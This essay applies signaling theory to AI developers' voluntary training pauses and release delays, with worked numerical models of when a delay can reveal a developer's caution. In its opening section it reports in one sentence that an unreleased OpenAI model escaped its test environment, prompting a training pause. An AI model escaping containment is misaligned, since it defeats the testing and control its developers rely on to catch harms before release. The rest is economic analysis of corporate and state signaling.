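# Voluntary restraint as a costly signal of an AI developer's caution

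## What restraint is supposed to reveal

Voluntary restraint in AI development means holding back when no law requires it. A company might pause the training of a model, delay or withhold a release, or move staff and computing power from making its systems more capable to making them safer. Such steps may reduce risk directly. They may also be evidence of how much the company cares about safety, which outsiders cannot observe and have to judge from its conduct. Signaling theory addresses how good that evidence can be. It is the part of economics and game theory that studies how better-informed parties convince less-informed ones when a claim alone would prove nothing.

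Suppose two AI developers announce, in identical press releases, that they will delay training their next model by six weeks for the sake of safety. One would give up a good deal of money and market position to avoid doing harm. The other would give up very little, but its managers have noticed that companies with a reputation for caution get an easier hearing from regulators and better job applicants. The announcement is good evidence of caution if the second kind of company would normally refuse to lose six weeks, but no evidence if both kinds would make it anyway. To judge which is true, an observer needs to know what each company would lose by the delay and gain from being believed, and can't learn this from the press releases.

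Real pauses have raised similar puzzles. On November 30, 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first large stage of building a model. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether anybody could tell this from "safety-washing", since the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside would blow the whistle. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had met similar doubts in August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training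 for Two Weeks* (Liu Xiaojie, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported one user's suspicion that "paused for safety" might become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. None of these doubters had evidence of a sham, but they had noticed that a sincere pause and a convenient one look alike from outside.

### Why caution is hidden, and who wants to know

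Economists call information private when one party to a transaction knows something the other cannot check. An AI company's caution is private partly because its work happens behind closed doors. After OpenAI's pause, Liu reported, people asked what evidence would let them verify that the company's safety work had met the required standard without relying on its own judgment. Inspections would only partly help, because they show what a company has already done. Outsiders mostly want to know what it will do when safety becomes expensive, and it may not yet have faced that choice.

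Staff cannot settle whether a developer is cautious by vouching for it. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that the people who draft a company's ethical principles may be sincere, and that the document may still be useless for predicting what the company will do.

Signaling models reduce a developer's caution to a single hidden quantity, its type, which is how much it is willing to give up for safety. The simplest models have two types: careful developers, which place a high value on avoiding harm, and careless ones, which place a low value on it. A careless developer in this sense need not be reckless or dishonest. A receiver is anyone who observes the developer's conduct and acts on it. Receivers need a basis for predicting which sacrifices the developer will make, including those that nobody outside would notice, but they don't need to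 know its motives.

Rivals are receivers with a lot at stake. A company deciding whether to slow down has to guess whether its competitors will do the same or use the time to overtake it, and the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to the passage StanislavKrym quoted. Regulators have too few inspectors to watch every company equally closely, so they must decide whose assurances to accept. Recruits are choosing where to work for years. Dario Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced Anthropic's delay, that the company has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He is not a neutral source, but if he is even roughly right, a reputation for caution is worth money, which gives careless developers a reason to want one too.

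Besides pausing or starting late, a developer can show restraint by withholding a finished model. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners but not to the public in April 2026, because it had concluded that the model's cybersecurity abilities made a broad release irresponsible. A developer can also reassign staff. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company had moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to safety projects. It can impose a waiting period on itself, such as the 14 days that Anthropic now waits before using a new model to improve future ones, which Gangwar (2026) described in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Or it can use computing power to monitor its own models,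 an overhead that OpenAI put at about 20% of the computation it monitors, according to Liu. Customers notice when they cannot buy a model, but outsiders mostly have to trust the developer's word that a hundred engineers changed jobs.

### Spence's diplomas

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973) gives the standard account of how an act can reveal a hidden type. In its model, an employer cannot tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. One group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Anyone can acquire an amount of education *y*, which in the basic example adds nothing to productivity. Its cost, in money and effort together, is *y* for the less productive group and *y*/2 for the more productive group. Suppose the employer believes that everyone with at least *y\** of education is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and pays them accordingly. Workers will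 then choose either no education or exactly *y\**, since any other amount adds cost without raising the wage. The less productive workers choose none if 1 > 2 − *y\**, and the more productive workers choose *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, so both conditions hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2. At a threshold of 1.5, a less productive worker would net 0.5 with the education and 1 without it, while a more productive worker would net 1.25 with it and 1 without it. The employer's belief is therefore correct, and nobody has a reason to act differently.

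Education works here as a signal, an observable act from which others draw conclusions about the sender. It is a costly signal because its cost makes it less worthwhile for one type than for the other. The outcome is a separating equilibrium, a stable situation in which the types act differently and others can therefore tell them apart.

The same labor market can also settle into a pooling equilibrium, in which all types act alike and the act reveals nothing. Suppose that half the workers belong to each group, and that the employer pays the average value of 1.5 to everyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to everyone without. Both groups then get the education, because any single worker who skipped it would be worse off, yet the employer learns nothing from it. Spence concluded that a job requirement can persist indefinitely while conveying no information. He also showed that if education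 cost both groups the same, it could never be informative in equilibrium. An expensive delay is therefore not enough to show that an AI developer is careful. The delay must also be a worse deal for a careless company than for a careful one, and the length that achieves this has to be worked out case by case.

A statement is cheap talk if making it takes almost no sacrifice, whether or not it is true. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) records that the White House obtained the same eight voluntary commitments from 15 leading AI companies in 2023. The signatures alone could hardly show which companies meant them most.

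Spence's theory has since been applied to more than job seekers. The Nobel Prize organization's page *A. Michael Spence* mentions firms that may use dividends to signal their profitability to investors. AI developers fit the original model less well in one respect. Spence had in mind many senders who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling, whereas the few leading AI companies signal to the same audience repeatedly.

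### Updating on a delay

A receiver starts with a prior, the probability they assign to a developer being careful before they see any signal. After the signal, they use Bayes's rule to revise the prior into a posterior. The revision depends on the ratio of the probability that a careful developer would act this way to the probability that a careless one would.

A regulator might think a company is as likely to be careful as not, and expect 80% of careful developers and 40% of careless ones to delay in the present circumstances. A delay should then raise the regulator's probability that the company is careful from 50% to about 67%. Going ahead on schedule should lower it to 25%, even if the company didn't intend that as a signal. If the regulator expected 80% of *both* types to delay, the probability would stay at 50%, however long the delay lasted. A skeptic who accepted the first set of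 figures but started at 10% would reach only about 18%, so two observers can reason correctly about the same delay and still disagree.

Separation and pooling are the extremes of this scale. Under full separation a delay makes the receiver certain, and under pooling the posterior equals the prior. Most real acts of restraint presumably fall somewhere between, but the receiver doesn't start out knowing the two likelihoods. Spence's employer can learn them by seeing how productive workers are once hired, and it revises its wage offers accordingly. An outsider watching AI companies gets much poorer feedback. If a company delays a model and nothing terrible happens, the delay may have prevented harm or there may have been no harm to prevent, so a mistaken belief about which companies are careful could last a long time.

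### Beneficence signaling

Rosenstock made an early attempt to apply this kind of thinking to AI developers as a group. She uses "beneficence signaling" to mean all the ways developers can express that their technology, and how they build it, are conducive to good outcomes for society. These include press releases, ethics principles, audits a company agrees to, scores on fairness tests, and anything the company visibly does or doesn't do. The company can't control which of these signals outsiders will treat as evidence.

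Her central claim is that a company's explicit statement of good intent signals good intent only if the companies that make such statements reliably behave well. She reasons from a simple game in which one player sees a coin land and sends one of two messages, and the other player guesses heads or tails. The messages have no meaning at first. They acquire one when the sender uses them consistently and the receiver learns the pattern, which happens easily as long as both want the guess to be right. Once the sender benefits from a wrong guess, the pattern starts to break down.

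It need not decay completely. Rosenstock's example is a vendor who sells 2 kg of rice as 5 kg. The cheated customer stops trusting the vendor but still trusts kilograms, because most people use the unit honestly. Vaguer measures, such as the bushel, make it easier to give slightly less each time without anyone objecting. The phrase "for safety" is surely closer to the bushel, since a developer can stretch it to cover a delay with several motives without saying anything false.

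Three of the considerations Rosenstock proposes for judging a signal bear directly on restraint. One is how easily a sender could fake it. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows an agility that a slow animal could not fake, whereas some harmless frogs copy the bright colors of poisonous ones. An announced delay looks more like the frog's coloring, at least until someone outside can check what the computers were doing in the meantime. Another is cost, which can keep a fakeable signal honest if honest senders can still bear it. Rosenstock treats cost and difficulty of faking as two views of the same thing, and cites a model she built with Cailin O'Connor in which either one allows cooperation to survive false apologies. That result requires players to meet repeatedly and some of them to risk trusting first.

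Workers, competitors, customers and regulators can interpret the same act of restraint differently, and its meaning can change over time, because a measure that earns rewards attracts people who want only the rewards. Anthropic illustrates the first problem. CGAIG, a governance center at Fudan University, reports that outside observers connected the company's call for an industry-wide slowdown with its plans to sell shares. The company went public on November 19 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), eleven days before it announced its own delay. A cynic can read the delay as a newly listed company's attempt to protect its reputation, but it could equally be read as a sign of caution, since the company now had public shareholders to disappoint.

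Rosenstock's paper offers a framework but no measurements of AI companies, so it cannot settle which of their acts meet its criteria. She warns against relying too heavily on promises, because every company would like credit for making them without the sacrifices of keeping them. She would look for broader signs of trustworthiness, including those a company gives off in its ordinary work.

### Revealing, binding and being useful

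Discussions of restraint often conflate three things it might accomplish. It might reveal that a developer is careful. It might bind the developer, so that careless conduct later would harm the developer or be impossible. Or it might make the model safer through the extra weeks or staff, whether or not outsiders know about it.

The distinction between revealing and binding is clearest in work on states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could convey believable information about what it wants, or change its own incentives and options so that threatening them would no longer benefit it or no longer be possible. The same distinction applies to companies. A developer that pauses once and can resume the next day may have revealed something about what it wants,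 but it has not bound itself. If it gave an outside body the power to block its next training run, it would be bound even if its managers did not care about safety.

Binding matters more when a sender's type can change. Patell and Guest stress that the usual models treat the type as fixed, while in reality leaders are replaced and the aims of those who remain can drift. Evidence about a company's present leadership therefore goes out of date. The two functions overlap, since a public promise may both convey an intention and put a reputation at risk. Definitions blur the distinction further. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, in a 2023 brief for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down. That describes binding, although their list of mechanisms also includes costs that a sender bears from the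 start.

A precaution can reveal less about a developer because it is useful. Spence observed that if education were too productive relative to its cost, everyone would invest heavily in it and it might stop working as a signal. The same is probably true of guarding a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because even a careless developer has commercial reasons to protect its most valuable property from thieves. Better security may therefore reduce risk considerably while revealing little about the company that adopts it. Conversely, a company that gave up a month of revenue for a pause in which it fixed nothing might reveal a great deal about its priorities without making anyone safer.

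Anthropic's November announcement contains some of each kind of claim. The company presented its restraint as useful, saying it wanted the time chiefly to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of its next model, meaning how reliably the model does what its makers intend. Amodei also presents the company's voluntary steps as revealing its convictions, calling them a "demonstration of our belief" in the rules he wants legislators to adopt. He is more tentative about binding the company, and writes only that it hopes to formalize the steps over time.

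## How long a delay must be to separate the types

Applying Spence's reasoning to a delay requires a cost for each week of waiting. The developer loses that week's profit, but its staff have more time to find dangerous flaws, which reduces the expected harm. The net cost of the week is the lost profit minus what the developer would pay for that reduction in harm. This net cost is *kC* for a careful developer and *kR* for a careless one. If both would lose the same profit, *kC* is smaller, because the careful developer would pay more to avoid the harm.

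The prize, *B*, is what a developer gains when outsiders are sure it is careful instead of sure it is careless. It might consist of a more favorable hearing from regulators and better job applicants. For now, we assume that *B* is worth the same to both types.

In an invented example, a week of delay costs either developer 100 in lost profit. The careful developer values the harm avoided at 60 and the careless one at 10, so *kC* is 40 and *kR* is 90. The prize is 360.

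### The window

Suppose outsiders believe that any developer that delays for at least *t* weeks is careful and that any other is careless. Like Spence's workers, a developer then has two sensible choices, no delay or a delay of exactly *t* weeks. It gets 0 if it doesn't delay and the prize minus *t* times its weekly cost if it does.

The careless developer has no reason to copy the delay if *B* − *kR* × *t* ≤ 0, which means that *t* must be at least *B*/*kR*. This is the imitation constraint. With the invented numbers it requires at least 360/90 = 4 weeks. The careful developer is willing to delay if *B* − *kC* × *t* ≥ 0, so *t* can be at most *B*/*kC*, or 360/40 = 9 weeks. A delay therefore separates the types when

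*B*/*kR* ≤ *t* ≤ *B*/*kC*.

The table shows what each type gains, after costs, from a delay that convinces outsiders.

| Length of delay | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 280 | 180 |
| 4 weeks | 200 | 0 |
| 6 weeks | 120 | −180 |
| 9 weeks | 0 | −450 |
| 10 weeks | −40 | −540 |

Both types would be willing to delay for two weeks, and neither would for ten. At exactly four weeks the careless developer is indifferent, and the usual convention is to assume it doesn't delay. If the delay were a few hours longer, it would strictly prefer not to. The range from 1 to 2 in Spence's education example comes from the same two conditions, with the extra wage as the prize.

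Every delay in the window identifies the careful developer equally well, but the developer keeps 200 of the prize after four weeks and none of it after nine. The shortest delay that satisfies the imitation constraint is the least-cost separating delay. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 3*, from a graduate course in game theory at MIT, that senders can do no better in any other separating equilibrium. The length of this delay, *B*/*kR*, depends on the careless developer's costs, not the careful one's. To decide whether six weeks was long enough, an outsider must therefore estimate what six weeks would have cost a company that cared little about safety, without published accounts from any company that describes itself that way.

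In Spence's model, education has no benefit beyond sorting workers, whereas each extra week of delay also avoids some harm. The careful developer values that weekly reduction in harm at 60, and the public might value it at more than 100. If so, weeks five to nine would be a net loss to the company but a net benefit to everyone else.

Doubling the prize to 720 doubles both ends of the window, to 8 and 18 weeks. A six-week delay is no longer convincing, because a careless developer would spend 540 on it to win 720. So if regulators and recruits begin to reward caution more generously, the same pause can stop being good evidence of caution.

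When models are more profitable, a shorter delay is enough to separate the types, but there is much less room for error. Suppose the profit lost in a week rises to 200 and the two developers' valuations of harm stay the same. Their net costs become 140 and 190, and the window runs from about 1.9 to 2.6 weeks. The window is narrow because the difference between the developers' valuations is now small relative to the profit they both lose.

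With the original numbers, Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks would fall inside the window and OpenAI's two-week pause would fall short of it. This is a coincidence of the numbers used and is not evidence about either company.

### Would a careful developer rather not have to prove it?

In the least-cost outcome, the careful developer bears a net cost of 160 to collect 360. It might do better if nobody delayed. To compare the two outcomes, assume that outsiders grant the prize in proportion to their confidence, so a developer they think is 75% likely to be careful gets 75% of *B*.

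If neither type delays, outsiders are left with their prior, *p*, and every developer gets *p* × *B*. Under separation the careful developer gets *B* − *kC* × (*B*/*kR*), which equals *B* × (1 − *kC*/*kR*), or 200. It therefore prefers the outcome without delays whenever

*p* > 1 − *kC*/*kR*,

which here is 5/9, or about 56%. The size of the prize drops out. The careless developer prefers that outcome at any prior, since it gets something instead of nothing.

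At a prior of 0.75, each developer gets 270 without a delay. Separation would reduce the careful developer's payoff by 70 and the careless one's by the full 270. Spence found that signaling in the job market could likewise leave both groups of workers worse off, and that the more productive group could gain only if the less productive group's share of the population exceeded the ratio of the two groups' costs. But the calculation for developers leaves out the effects on other people. When nobody delays, a regulator cannot tell which company to inspect more closely.

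This pooling outcome depends on what outsiders would conclude from a delay they did not expect. If everyone assumed that a pause was a cover story for a failed training run, as one user did after OpenAI's pause, pausing would gain a company no credibility, and no company would pause for that purpose. Outsiders would then never see evidence against their suspicion. Spence observed that an employer can likewise keep a belief about highly educated applicants because none ever apply.

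### The intuitive criterion

In 1987, In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the intuitive criterion, a test for such beliefs. It applies to an act that nobody takes in a supposed equilibrium. The receiver rules out every type that would lose by taking the act even if it produced the most favorable belief possible. The equilibrium fails the test if some remaining type would then be sure to gain by taking the act.

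The pooling outcome at a prior of 0.75, in which neither type delays and both get 270, fails this test. A careless developer that delays for *t* weeks gets at most 360 − 90*t*, which is less than 270 if *t* is more than 1. A careful developer that outsiders believe gets 360 − 40*t*, which is more than 270 if *t* is less than 2.25. Any delay between 1 and 2.25 weeks would therefore benefit only the careful type. At a week and a half, for example, the careful developer would get 300 and the careless one at most 225. Wolitzky describes the reasoning as an implicit speech. By pausing, the developer in effect tells outsiders to believe it, because a careless company would have had no reason to pause and make the speech.

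Delays longer than necessary are also ruled out. Suppose outsiders demand six weeks. Five weeks would cost a careless developer 450, more than the whole prize, so outsiders should be convinced after five. The same argument applies to any delay longer than four weeks. With only two types, the least-cost separating delay is the only outcome left.

A delay of a week and a half was enough to upset the pooling outcome, but separation takes four weeks because the careless developer then has less to lose by delaying. While nobody delays, it gets 270, which is more than the 225 it would get by making the short pause. Once outsiders expect careful developers to pause, a company that carries on as usual looks careless and gets 0, so copying the short pause becomes attractive.

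The economist Joseph Stiglitz raised this as an objection to the criterion itself, and *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) works through it for Spence's model. If outsiders foresee that careless developers will copy the pause, they learn nothing from it. The careful developer that started it ends up with 270 − 60 = 210, less than it had before, so it should not have paused. The criterion changes what outsiders believe about a company that pauses but not what they believe about one that doesn't, and those two beliefs cannot both be right.

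Cho and Kreps wrote that their criterion was "not completely intuitive". Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, thought its least appealing feature was how much influence it gives to a few bad types. Even if 99% of used cars were sound, the owners of sound cars would still have to offer long warranties to set themselves apart from the other 1%. Likewise, in the delay model, a careful developer would get about 356 without delaying at a prior of 99%, but the criterion still selects the four-week delay, which leaves it with 200.

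*Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1993) proposed an alternative called undefeated equilibrium, in which the receiver interprets an unexpected act as an attempt to switch to another complete equilibrium. Zeng builds a related criterion that, in the two-type case, selects whichever outcome is better for the high type. With the invented numbers, this criterion selects a four-week delay when the prior is below 5/9 and no delay otherwise.

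In *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, Schmidt and Buell (2014) studied people's choices in an experimental game between a firm and an outside investor. The intuitive criterion predicted those choices poorly, and the undefeated test did better. The result may not carry over to AI regulators, but it matters for judging a company that does not pause. If outsiders reasoned according to Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion, carrying on as usual would always expose a developer as careless. If the undefeated test describes them better, a company that people already trust may be able to carry on without arousing suspicion, and signaling delays should be more common among companies that people doubt.

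### A ceiling on delay

The example so far assumes that every developer can wait four weeks. Suppose instead that competition is so fierce that no firm could survive a delay of more than two weeks. A careless developer would gain 360 by copying a two-week delay that costs it only 180. No feasible delay is long enough to satisfy the imitation constraint, so delay cannot separate the types, however sincere the careful developer is.

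If the prior is 0.75, both types can end up delaying for the full two weeks. Outsiders then learn nothing from the delay and award 270 to each, which leaves 190 for the careful developer and 90 for the careless one. Both would prefer that neither delayed, but a developer that stopped delaying alone would look careless. Cho and Sobel (1990) prove a general version of this result in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*. When signals have an upper limit, types can pool only at that limit. Under their test, which is stricter than the intuitive criterion, outsiders attribute an unexpected signal to the type that would send it for the smaller reward. This rules out pooling on a delay of ten days, for example.

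A skeptical regulator can learn from a two-week pause even though a trusting one learns nothing from it. If the regulator initially puts the probability that a developer is careful at 25%, a pause that every developer made would earn only 90, less than the 180 it costs a careless developer. In equilibrium, all careful developers and a third of careless ones pause. A pause then raises the probability that a developer is careful from 25% to 50%, which makes it worth exactly 180 and leaves careless developers indifferent between pausing and not pausing.

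*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) finds the same pattern among states that try to deter an attack by making it costly for themselves to back down. When the largest cost they can create is too small, states that would not fight will bluff, and the result is either pooling or a partial separation of this kind.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) describes one mechanism that might limit how long AI developers can delay a release. Two companies each choose when to release a model that improves with time, and whoever releases first gets more than half the market. If both planned to release on the same day, either could gain by going slightly earlier, so the release dates get earlier until releasing first is worth no more than waiting and releasing second. Both companies release sooner than a monopolist would and sooner than would be best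 for society, and a larger first-mover advantage makes the release earlier still. The paper is preliminary and its two companies have no hidden types, so it gives a reason to expect a ceiling on delay but no estimate of that ceiling in weeks.

Qi connects the model with Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a commitment to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing. Nine months later, Anthropic announced a six-week delay, so the limit, if there is one, probably depends on the state of the race.

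A ceiling on the delay prevents separation only when it is lower than *B*/*kR*. If rivals slow down together, each can delay longer. Reducing the reward for being thought careful also helps, because a shorter delay is then enough to separate the types. If that reward were 180 instead of 360, a two-week delay would be just long enough, and the careful developer would still come out 100 ahead. A regulator could therefore learn more from companies' pauses by promising smaller rewards for them.

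Separation can also fail if delays come only in certain lengths. In Spence's example, people can buy education only in lumps of one or three units, but the amounts that would separate the types lie between one and two. Suppose a developer can reschedule a release only to slots 3 or 12 weeks away. A careless developer would accept the three-week delay, at a cost of 270, and even a careful developer would reject the twelve-week delay, which would cost it 480. Neither slot separates the types, although a delay between 4 and 9 weeks still would.

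### A delay that would have happened anyway

Now suppose that the careful developer learns much more from the first five weeks of extra testing, and values the harm avoided at 120 in each of those weeks and at 60 in every later week. It would wait five weeks even if nobody were watching, because each of those weeks is worth 20 more to it than the profit it loses. A careless developer still loses 90 a week on balance, so copying the delay would cost it 450 for a prize of 360. The types therefore separate, and the careful developer bears no extra cost to signal. If the especially valuable testing took only three weeks, the careful developer would add a fourth week only to be believed, at a net cost of 40.

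Sawada and colleagues make a similar distinction for states, which spend on military preparations up to a point because they want to be prepared, and may spend beyond that point only to show resolve. A careful developer doesn't have to know that it is signaling. Spence remarked that people who invest in education need not think of it as signaling either.

A pause is therefore informative if a careless company would have kept going, even if the company that paused would have done so in any case. To dismiss the pause as evidence, a critic needs to show that a careless company would have paused too, for instance because it had other work to do in those weeks, as may happen when a delay has mixed motives. By the same reasoning, a painful pause is not necessarily more convincing than a comfortable one, because what matters is how painful it would have been for a company with different values.

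### What the result depends on

Real developers come in more than two types. Suppose there is also a middling one that values the harm avoided at 40, so that it loses a net 60 for each week of delay, and that being recognized as middling is worth 180. It needs a two-week delay to set itself apart from the careless developer. The careful developer now needs five weeks instead of four, because it must deter the middling one as well. The intuitive criterion also becomes too weak to select a single outcome. As Wolitzky explains, a middling type that departs from a pool can be sure only that outsiders will treat it as middling or better, which may not make the departure worthwhile. In a three-type example of Zeng's, the two better types send the same signal in the outcome that survives his own test, so an observer could rule out the worst type but not recognize the best.

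The delay also has to be observable. If a careless developer announced a pause but secretly kept half its work going, it would lose a net 45 a week, and the shortest delay that separates the types would double to eight weeks. If it could hide more than five-ninths of the work, it would lose less than the 40 a week that the careful developer loses in a real pause, and no delay would separate them. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, finds a similar effect among job applicants who may use AI to write their applications. When imitation becomes easier for weaker applicants, stronger ones have to produce more to stand out, and the extra effort can exceed what the AI saves them.

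Checking a signal is seldom free. Wolitzky discusses a model in which the receiver must pay to observe the signal. If every sender were certain to send it, the receiver would stop paying to look, and the weaker type would then stop sending it. Checking therefore continues only if some weak senders skip the signal. A regulator that verified pauses would face the same difficulty, because its inspections are worth their cost only while some companies might fail them.

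With one receiver, *B* is a single number that everyone can use to set the threshold. A real developer has several audiences, and the careless type will copy a delay if the combined rewards from those audiences exceed the delay's cost. Suppose a regulator knows that its own favor is worth 360 and accepts four weeks as proof of caution, while recruits and customers respond to the same delay with rewards worth another 180. The careless type would then receive 540 for a delay that costs it 360. To prevent copying, the regulator would have had to ask for six weeks, which it could know only if it knew what everyone else was offering.

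Finally, a careless developer may have more to gain from a reputation for caution than a careful one, for example because it has more to fear from inspections. That raises the lower end of the window without changing the upper end. If the reputation were worth more than 810 to the careless developer and still 360 to the careful one, the careless developer would gain by copying even a nine-week delay, the longest the careful developer would accept.

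## Which kinds of cost can reveal caution

A developer that delays a model to signal caution loses time that it can't recover, whatever it does later. A developer that publicly promises to pause if a model fails a safety test loses nothing when it makes the promise, and may never lose anything. Political scientists have studied this difference closely because it arises whenever a state wants others to believe its threats or reassurances.

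In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways a leader can make a signal costly. Tying hands means creating a cost that the leader will bear only if they fail to follow through, such as voters' anger at a broken commitment. Sinking costs means incurring a cost at the outset, for example by mobilizing troops. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They also do better on average by tying hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

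In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) pointed out that these two methods differ in two respects. Sunk costs come immediately, whatever the sender does next, while the costs of tied hands come later and depend on what the sender does. The other two combinations are installment costs, which come later whatever the sender does, and reducible costs, which come immediately but can be recovered if the sender does what it said it would. For example, a threat to move out after a quarrel is more believable when the bags are already packed, because the effort of packing is wasted only if the person stays.

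| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does following through reduce it? | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, to nothing | A public pledge to pause if a model fails a safety test |
| Sunk | Now | No | Revenue already lost by delaying a launch |
| Installment | Later | No | A standing safety budget |
| Reducible | Now | Yes | A bond that a trustee returns if the developer keeps its promise |

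### Sorting real acts of restraint

A delayed launch is harder to classify than the table suggests, because it starts as a series of installments and becomes a sunk cost week by week. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes the policy writer Dean W. Ball's argument that AI companies have only a few months after a release to earn good margins on a model before competitors catch up. Ball was worried about government limits on releases, but a voluntary delay uses up the same months. When a company announces a six-week delay, it hasn't lost any revenue yet, and it could change its mind after one week. Outsiders therefore have more reason to be impressed at the end of the delay than at the announcement.

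A safety budget is a weaker signal of caution if the developer can later cut it. Quek separates installments that the sender of a signal cannot escape from those it can stop paying. A ten-year contract for outside testing, with no right to cancel, is the first kind. An announced annual budget is the second, since the developer's board can cut it next year. The announcement is believable only if the developer would face some penalty for cutting the budget, which is a form of tying hands.

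Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. Quek notes that when the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. An AI company that publicly promises a pause, forgoes revenue during it and hires safety staff for the years afterwards also sends a mixed signal, and some parts of that signal deserve more trust than others.

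In their 2023 brief for CSET, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four categories to AI. They classed public commitments to test models as tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. Their examples of installment costs include continuing verification of AI systems, and tools that track how data centers use their chips. Their examples of reducible costs include investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand.

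Some of these examples are better evidence of a developer's caution than others. The brief also lists licensing and registration requirements as sunk costs, but a company that meets a legal requirement shows only that it obeys the law. Investment in interpretability may not distinguish careful developers from careless ones, because a more interpretable model helps any developer that wants to find faults in its product. By contrast, a bomb shelter, one of Quek's examples of a reducible cost, benefits a government mainly if it carries out its threat to fight.

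The two company cases in CSET's brief are OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document about the model's risks released with it, and Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude chatbot, which the brief classes as an installment cost. Researchers welcomed the system card, but Imbrie, Daniels and Toner judged it less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety. The release of ChatGPT four months earlier had pushed competitors to hurry their own safety reviews and overshadowed the card. The brief also warns that commercial actors may think about costs differently from governments, so there is reason to be careful about applying to companies a scheme that political scientists designed for troop movements.

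### Do people respond to the difference?

Quek tested the four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults recruited online. All read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek randomly varied the kind and size of the cost X bore in making the threat, with the size set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. He then asked how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average answers were as follows.

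| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

With the first three kinds, a small cost made the threat no more believable than no cost at all. The averages fell slightly, but the drop could be chance. Fearon had conjectured that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve. Only reducible costs helped at both levels. Installment costs did worst, since even the rise from 4.00 to 4.35 could be chance. Quek suggests this is because people discount future costs.

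The participants were judging a threat of war by an imaginary country, so the results are not direct evidence about AI companies. If the pattern carried over, a token delay would gain a developer little credibility, and a modest bond would gain it more than an equally modest donation. But people may overlook good evidence. In an earlier experiment by Quek, senders with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, yet receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not they saw the signal.

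### When the careless developer has more to gain

A more serious difficulty is that a careless developer may value a reputation for caution more than a careful developer does. It has more to fear from inspections, and if outsiders trust it enough not to check, it can skip tests and launch early.

Suppose that racing on unchecked is worth 540 to the careless developer, on top of the 360 that trust is worth to either type. The careless developer now stands to gain 900 and loses 90 for each week of delay, so it will copy any delay shorter than 10 weeks. The careful developer will still wait at most nine weeks, so no delay can distinguish the two. At eight weeks, for example, the careful developer comes out 40 ahead and the careless one 180 ahead.

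In general, if the prizes are *BC* for the careful type and *BR* for the careless type, delay can separate them only when

*BR*/*BC* ≤ *kR*/*kC*.

Here each week of delay costs the careless developer 2.25 times as much as it costs the careful developer, but the careless developer gains 2.5 times as much from being believed.

Even partial separation is impossible in this case. With each week of delay, the careless developer loses a tenth of its prize and the careful developer loses a ninth, so any gain in reputation that persuaded the careful developer to wait longer would also persuade the careless one. Outsiders would have no reason to think better of the companies that waited longest, and would be left with their prior. They might even have reason to think worse of those companies, because only a careless developer would wait nine and a half weeks to be trusted. Once outsiders realized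 this, the careless developer would not wait that long either.

The condition is stricter for signals that cost both types the same, such as burning a sum of money. The right-hand side of the inequality is then 1, so the signal fails if the careless developer has even slightly more to gain than the cautious one.

### A game about states

*Demonstrating Restraint* examines this problem when a deceiver has the most to gain. Patell and Guest imagine that one country, State A, is about to acquire AI powerful enough to overwhelm any rival. State B fears for its survival and can attack first. State A is either restrained, and would gain nothing by threatening B's survival, or aggressive, and would gain *VD* by doing so. State B knows the probability of each type but not which one it faces.

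The game has three steps:

1. State A learns its type and chooses a signal of size *m*.
2. State B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack costs each side *c* and ends the game.
3. If B has not attacked, A acquires its decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Exploitation costs B an amount *VB*, which is more than *c*. If A leaves B alone, both sides get 0.

State B would therefore rather fight now than suffer exploitation later, but would most like to be left in peace.

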